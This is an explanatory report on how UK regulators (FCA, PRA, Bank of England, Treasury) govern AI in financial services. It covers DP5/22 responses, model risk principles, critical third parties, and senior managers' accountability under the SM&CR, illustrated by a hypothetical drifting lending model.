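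Most respondents to DP5/22 said parts of data regulation were not sufficient to manage the risks of AI models, and only two thought the existing data rules were enough. Some cited access and privacy, for example when a firm needs data to monitor bias, and others cited data quality and management. Respondents also noted there was no common standard for data quality.

Many respondents saw no barriers to using AI, while most found data regulation insufficient. Both can be true, because rules that leave firms free to use AI may do too little to control it. The first finding has had more attention. When Breeden summarised the responses for Parliament in April 2026, she repeated it but did not mention the second.

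One respondent gave an example of a clear data rule that is hard to apply to AI. People can ask a firm to erase their personal data, and according to regulatory guidance this right extends to data used to train AI. Removing the influence of a customer's record from a trained model is harder than deleting the record from a database, and the developer may have to train the model again.

Many respondents wanted the regulators to align their data definitions and to coordinate with each other and with authorities abroad. Several wanted to know what bias and fairness mean under the Equality Act and the Consumer Duty. Others asked about explainability, products bought from suppliers, or how to rate the risk of an AI model. Respondents generally wanted practical guidance with case studies, and some suggested a single stocktake of the relevant law. Many thought clearer expectations would help competition,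 since smaller firms find it harder to cope with uncertainty.

### Ideas from abroad

The regulators asked which foreign approaches were worth copying, and several respondents liked the risk tiers in the EU's draft AI Act. These set stricter requirements as the potential for harm increases and ban some uses. A firm could then concentrate on its riskiest systems.

One respondent objected that the tiers judged risk only by the impact on people, which may be the wrong test for a regulator concerned with the soundness of banks. Algorithmic trading, for example, might not count as high risk even though it could threaten financial stability. The final Act's list of high-risk uses does leave out algorithmic trading. It includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so it would probably cover our bank's model. Copying the tiers would therefore be more useful to the FCA than to the PRA or the Bank.

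A number of respondents preferred the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which they thought also worked for AI. Several pointed to the Singapore financial regulator's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The regulator has also published free software to help firms apply the principles, and case studies of firms doing so, including the problems they ran into. One respondent thought the software could be especially useful to smaller organisations.

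Respondents also listed technical standards, including international standards on bias in AI systems and the robustness of neural networks. The regulators had suggested that firms could use standards to show that their systems reach a certain quality, perhaps above the legal minimum. A supplier's use of a recognised standard would make our bank's checks easier, but it would not show that the model's prices are fair to the bank's customers. Some respondents warned that adding standards while the technology was changing quickly could create uncertainty.

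### The PRA's model risk principles

The clearest change since DP5/22 is in model risk. In May 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority published its final principles in *SS1/23*, which took effect on 17 May 2024. They cover every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought it. The principles are supervisory expectations, which are less formal than rules, but a bank that ignores them can expect its supervisors to intervene.

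Under the five principles, our bank should list the pricing model and rate its risk, and have proper governance for models. The model's development and use should meet set standards, including for the data behind it. People independent of those who built or chose the model should validate it. The bank should also have ways to limit the damage if the model performs badly, such as restricting its use. The principles also cover models from outside suppliers, so the bank can't skip validation just because the supplier has done some.

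The PRA did not write a separate principle for AI and addressed its risks only to the extent that they apply to models in general. However, a bank may consider poor explainability or possible bias when it rates a model's complexity, so an opaque model can get a higher rating and closer scrutiny. This partly fills the gap on explainability, but the bank still has no standard for how much explanation is enough.

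The other limit is that the final policy applies only to firms with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements, although the PRA had proposed to cover all UK banks (Prudential Regulation Authority, *PS6/23*, 2023). A large high street bank is likely to be covered, but a small lender that buys the same pricing model may not be, so its customers rely more on the Consumer Duty.

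Respondents to DP5/22 thought the principles were sufficient for AI, though some points could be strengthened or clarified. The PRA returned to the question in October 2025, when it met chief risk officers from 21 firms (Prudential Regulation Authority, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The topics included explainability, independent validation, and overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on new cases.

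The Bank held three other roundtables in late 2025, with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. Several participants praised SS1/23 as pragmatic and helpful to adoption, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. But firms also suggested current ways of managing model risk might not be sustainable as AI and more autonomous systems spread. A team that can carefully validate 50 models a year will struggle with 500, especially if suppliers keep changing them. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Bank intended to build on the principles that year, using examples of good practice from firms.

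### Critical third parties

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 also created the power to oversee critical suppliers. The regulators' rules for these suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury has designated it. The Treasury designated no companies for the next eighteen months. Parliament's Treasury Committee complained about the delay and called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

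The Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four critical third parties in July 2026. Its press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, describes all four as cloud service providers. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist developer of AI models such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

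The committee has got what it wanted on cloud providers, but only part of what it wanted on AI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, and the regulators could oversee those services if they count as systemic. A separate AI company could also be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability.

A designated company must manage the risks to its critical services and keep the regulators and its customers informed, particularly during major incidents. It must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. The regulators can gather information, make rules for these companies and enforce those rules. But they oversee only the resilience of the services, according to the FCA's *UK financial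 regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Firms remain responsible for their own suppliers.

Under the critical third parties regime, the regulators may now oversee the cloud company that runs our example bank's pricing model, while the smaller supplier that built the model stays outside the regime. An outage at the cloud company concerns the regulators as well as the bank, but the regime does not cover overcharging by a model that runs without technical faults.

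### AI and cyberattacks

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury gave firms more advice on attackers who use AI, in a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models). They told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can work about as fast as AI-driven attacks, and to be able to recover quickly from disruption.

They also asked firms to consider the "effective practices" on cyber resilience that the three regulators had published in October 2025. If an attack took our bank's lending offline, the bank would still have to meet the operational resilience rules described above.

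## Who answers for AI inside a firm, and whether guidance is needed

The rules described so far mostly bind firms, but the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) makes named people answerable for parts of a firm. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for what their banks had done. AI could cause a similar problem, because a model can turn down thousands of customers without any one person deciding to.

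### How the SM&CR assigns liability

The most senior jobs in a firm are Senior Management Functions, and the regulators must approve the people who hold them. Each holder has a statement of responsibilities. The rules also list Prescribed Responsibilities, such as responsibility for the firm's policies against financial crime, and a firm must assign these to named senior managers.

The regulators can take action against a senior manager if they can show three things:

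- The firm breached a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the part of the firm where the breach happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

A manager is therefore not liable just because a model failed in their department. The regulators can also act against managers who break the conduct rules, which require them to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively.

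In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 under the conduct rules. The bank's move to a new IT platform in 2018 had gone badly wrong, and the PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a supplier's assurances about an AI model could face the same criticism.

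### A lending model that drifts

Suppose that in January a lender launches a model that approves or refuses personal loans. The model has learned that people who receive many small payments tend to have unstable incomes. In March a large delivery company starts paying its drivers daily instead of monthly. The drivers earn as much as before, but the model now treats them as risky. By June it has refused 600 drivers it would have accepted in February.

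These refusals are not automatically a breach, because nobody has a right to a loan. But the FCA and the PRA require firms to have effective processes to identify and monitor their risks. If nobody at the lender checked whether the refusals still made sense, the lender may have broken that rule, and perhaps the Consumer Duty as well.

Three managers might have to answer for a firm's use of AI. According to DP5/22, the chief operations officer (the SMF24 role) is responsible for technology systems, and the chief risk officer (SMF4) manages the firm's risk controls. Banks, insurers and the largest FCA-regulated firms must also put a senior manager in charge of each of their activities, so whoever runs lending, for example, is responsible for the AI used in lending.

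Which manager is most exposed depends on what went wrong. It would probably be the chief operations officer if a software upgrade had corrupted the payment data, or the chief risk officer if the risk team had never tested how the model handles irregular pay. In the drivers' case it is probably the head of lending, whose job is to decide who gets a loan. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager in this position is unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk. The regulators could also pursue more than one of them.

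A small lender may have neither a chief operations officer nor a chief risk officer under the regime. In that case, its chief executive or another director would probably answer for the model.

### What reasonable steps might be

The existing guidance on reasonable steps doesn't mention AI and draws on enforcement cases from before autonomous software was common. DP5/22 suggested considering what steps are reasonable at each stage of an AI system's life, and asked questions about each stage without answering them.

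Before launch, the head of lending should find out what data the model learned from and whether it included people with irregular incomes. The test results should cover different kinds of applicant, because a model can do well on average and still do badly for drivers. Someone with the right skills should approve the launch and any big update, as IOSCO recommends. The lender also needs a way to switch the model off and keep making loans.

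Monitoring the model in use is hard because the default rate doesn't cover the drivers it refused, who never got loans and so can't default. The default rate could stay at 2% while the approval rate for drivers fell from 70% to 40%, and a head of lending who saw only the default rate would think the model was working well. Reasonable monitoring would probably have to include approval rates for different groups, changes in the input data, and a manual check on a sample of refusals. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) says the FCA expects firms to understand drift and monitor for it continuously.

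The regulators asked whether firms should have to provide redress by reversing a model's decisions or compensating people. The lender could reassess everyone it had refused since March, but some of those drivers will have borrowed elsewhere. A driver who borrowed £5,000 at 25% instead of 10% would pay up to £750 more in interest over a year. Reassessing the drivers doesn't excuse poor monitoring in the spring, but a manager who learned of the problem in June and left the model running until August would be in a much worse position.

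Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after being advised that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The firm adds imperfect safeguards. The tool cuts the average time to reach an outcome from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same outcome as before, but it fails the other 5% badly. The firm's lawyers see strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but consider the point arguable under the current regime.

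The benefit to the 95% helps to justify launching the tool, but it is little evidence of whether the manager did enough for the other 5%. That may depend on how soon the firm could have spotted the failures. If they showed up in complaints during the first week, the good pilot would be a weak defence for failures in the tenth week.

### Three ways to make responsibility clearer

DP5/22 raised three options. The regulators could create a Prescribed Responsibility for AI or, going further, a new Senior Management Function. They could create a certification function for staff who build or run AI systems. Or they could leave the roles unchanged and publish guidance on what reasonable steps mean for AI.

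Certification for algorithmic trading already covers people who approve the launch of a trading algorithm or changes to it, and those with significant responsibility for monitoring it or deciding whether it complies with the rules. The firm, not the regulator, must certify every year that they are fit for the job. A similar rule for AI might require the lender to certify the data scientist who approves each new version of the model. That could improve the work, but it would not settle which senior manager answers for the result. The regulators asked no specific question about this option.

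### The case for one responsible person

The case for a Prescribed Responsibility for AI rests on the SM&CR's premise that managers take more care if they know beforehand that they will have to answer for a failure. With AI they may not know, because several people can be responsible for one model and each may assume that another is watching it. A Prescribed Responsibility would remove that doubt by requiring the firm to name someone. If that person also has the authority and knowledge to intervene, the firm should control its AI better.

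Some respondents to DP5/22 accepted this argument and said a new responsibility would encourage meaningful accountability. Two added that it would give the regulators a single person to contact. IOSCO also suggests in its guidance that regulators consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI, though not necessarily just one.

In larger firms, existing duties already cover AI, and the firm can choose to mention it in a manager's statement of responsibilities. This is an argument against guidance, but managers can be unsure who is responsible even when the rules leave no gap. The AI Public-Private Forum had reported such uncertainty, and several respondents to DP5/22 asked for clarity on who is accountable for AI within a firm.

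Opponents also said AI has too many uses for one person to oversee. The same manager can hardly judge a lending model, a claims system and a trading algorithm. This is a good argument against making one person answer for every AI decision, but the responsibility could be narrower. Financial crime can also occur almost anywhere in a bank, and the existing Prescribed Responsibility for it covers the firm's policies and procedures. A similar responsibility for AI could cover the list of systems, the testing standards and the process for reporting problems, while the head of lending stayed responsible for lending.

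Two respondents worried that responsibility for AI would overload the chief operations officer, who would most likely be given it. A firm could choose someone else, though a small firm may have nobody suitable. If overseeing AI is too much work to add to an executive's job, that raises the question of who is doing it now.

The regulators themselves questioned whether AI was yet important or widespread enough to justify a new role. That objection has weakened as more firms have adopted AI. The case for a narrow Prescribed Responsibility is reasonable, but the case for a new Senior Management Function is much weaker. Under either one, the head of lending would still not know how much monitoring is enough.

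### Whether a human reviewer helps

A firm might try to avoid these problems by having a person check the model's decisions. An underwriter who knows that the delivery company now pays daily could spot the mistake. But reviewers may accept whatever the model recommends (automation bias) or overrule it when it is right.

Suppose a lender's model refuses loans to 100 people, 10 of them wrongly. A tired reviewer catches only 3 of the 10 mistakes and approves 5 people who will not repay. That leaves 7 wrong refusals and 5 bad loans, or 12 mistakes instead of 10. The review may still be worthwhile if wrong refusals do more harm than bad loans, but the lender will not know unless it tests its reviewers as well as its model. In DP5/22, the regulators accepted that human review has limits and thought firms should check its accuracy.

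The law sometimes requires human involvement. In 2022 Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. A firm could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person could usually require a human to review the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office said human involvement had to be meaningful, so a firm could not avoid Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp the model's decisions.

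The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Firms may now make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests, but tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. A decision still counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

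The law now relies more on people to challenge decisions afterwards. This protects poorly against drift, because a driver who doesn't know that the model has misread their pay has little reason to complain. In *Regulating AI*, Tisbury describes a plan by the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### What respondents wanted

Question 12 was about whether firms' governance structures were adequate for AI. Most respondents said these were adequate or that firms were already adapting them, according to the Bank of England's feedback statement. Some wanted a central committee to approve AI across the firm, while others preferred to leave accountability with each business area, though a firm can do both. A few wanted more data science skills in audit and compliance teams.

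This confidence is a little surprising, given respondents' worries about weak oversight and a lack of skills. Perhaps they thought the committees and reporting lines were fine but the people in them needed to know more about AI.

Most respondents to Question 13 opposed a new Prescribed Responsibility. Besides the objections above, some said it would not be technology-neutral. On Question 14, most wanted guidance on reasonable steps, provided it was practical. Three respondents stressed that the regulators should work out its content with industry. Some opposed any guidance, and three of them thought it could duplicate or confuse what already existed.

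These answers suit senior managers, because a new responsibility would make them accountable for more, while guidance would help them show that they had done enough. But guidance would also help customers if it led the head of lending to look at loan refusals as well as defaults.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The regulators published those answers in October 2023 but had not issued the guidance when Parliament's Treasury Committee examined AI in finance two years later. According to the law firm BCLP, Jessica Rusu, who had signed the foreword to DP5/22 for the FCA, told the committee that the FCA would not introduce prescriptive AI rules. The FCA and the PRA also told the committee that firms did not need a dedicated senior manager for AI.

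In its report of 20 January 2026, the committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and said they were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The committee also called for AI stress tests and the designation of critical third parties.

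The guidance for senior managers was close to what respondents had asked for in answer to Question 14. The committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex, opaque tools. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it also seems to have heard that worry about personal liability was holding back the use of AI.

The Bank rejected the "wait and see" label on 1 April. In her reply, Breeden cited DP5/22 as evidence of work going back several years and said the responses still informed the Bank's approach. She also pointed to the PRA's model risk principles, the surveys of firms, the roundtables, and a group of outside experts called the AI Consortium. The model risk principles do answer the charge of inaction, but much of the rest is information gathering. Breeden didn't discuss senior managers' liability, which the committee had left to the FCA. The Bank had already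 said in October 2025 that it would consider whether AI-specific guidance would help firms, according to Latham & Watkins' *10 Key Focus Areas for UK Regulated Financial Services Firms in 2026*.

The FCA responded to the committee's report by promising more guidance, but maintained that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when a firm outsources the system. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the complaint that holding managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand is too burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect them to have some understanding. The drivers' case supports the FCA, because the head of lending would not need to understand the model's mathematics to notice that approvals for one group had collapsed.

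In June Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, said the regulator would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The FCA was talking to firms about governance, testing, customer outcomes and explainability, so it was involving industry, as the three respondents had wanted.

### The Mills Review and AI agents

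The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills to look further ahead. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, predicts that customers and firms will increasingly let AI start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. One in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them. None of the review's seven recommendations is for a dedicated senior manager for AI.

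Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer at TLT, thinks the review shows that "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer as AI starts to act for people. For example, if a customer's AI agent moved their savings to an unsuitable account, the bank that accepted the money, the company that built the agent and the customer who set its instructions might all blame each other. The SM&CR applies only to the managers of regulated firms.

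In November the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA told financial firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

### Whether the FCA's examples answer the question

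The FCA published its promised examples of good practice and areas for improvement on 19 October 2026. They come from its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry, and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists three areas they cover: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*).

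The publication met the committee's deadline, though it came three years after the feedback statement. It probably does not tell senior managers what they must do. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, said the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations", according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

The examples only partly answer the question in DP5/22. One difficulty is that they can't set the legal standard. If the FCA praises a bank for checking its model every week, a small lender still has to work out whether a monthly check is reasonable for its own model. Examples of bad practice are more useful, because a manager who does something the FCA has publicly criticised will struggle to argue that it was reasonable. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

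Enforcement cases may further clarify managers' responsibilities for AI, as past cases helped shape the existing guidance. Lawyers expect the FCA to crack down on failings in the use of AI it has found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Relying on cases would make the standard clearer only after some managers had been punished for not meeting it.

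### A lighter regime

The government and the regulators are also changing the SM&CR, mainly to make it less burdensome. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification regime from legislation so that the regulators could replace it with something more flexible. On 22 April 2026 the FCA confirmed a first set of reforms, which the law firm Katten describes as part of a wider effort to cut unnecessary burdens while keeping individual accountability. A new certification function or Prescribed Responsibility for AI would go against that trend.

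A Bill would go further by letting the regulators require only notification, not prior approval, for some senior appointments. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) says that other roles would still need approval, and that firms would remain responsible for assessing the people they appoint by notification. This could matter for AI because DP5/22 suggested that the regulators might ask about it when interviewing candidates for senior roles. If a role no longer needs approval, the firm itself would have to check whether the candidate understands the models they will answer for.
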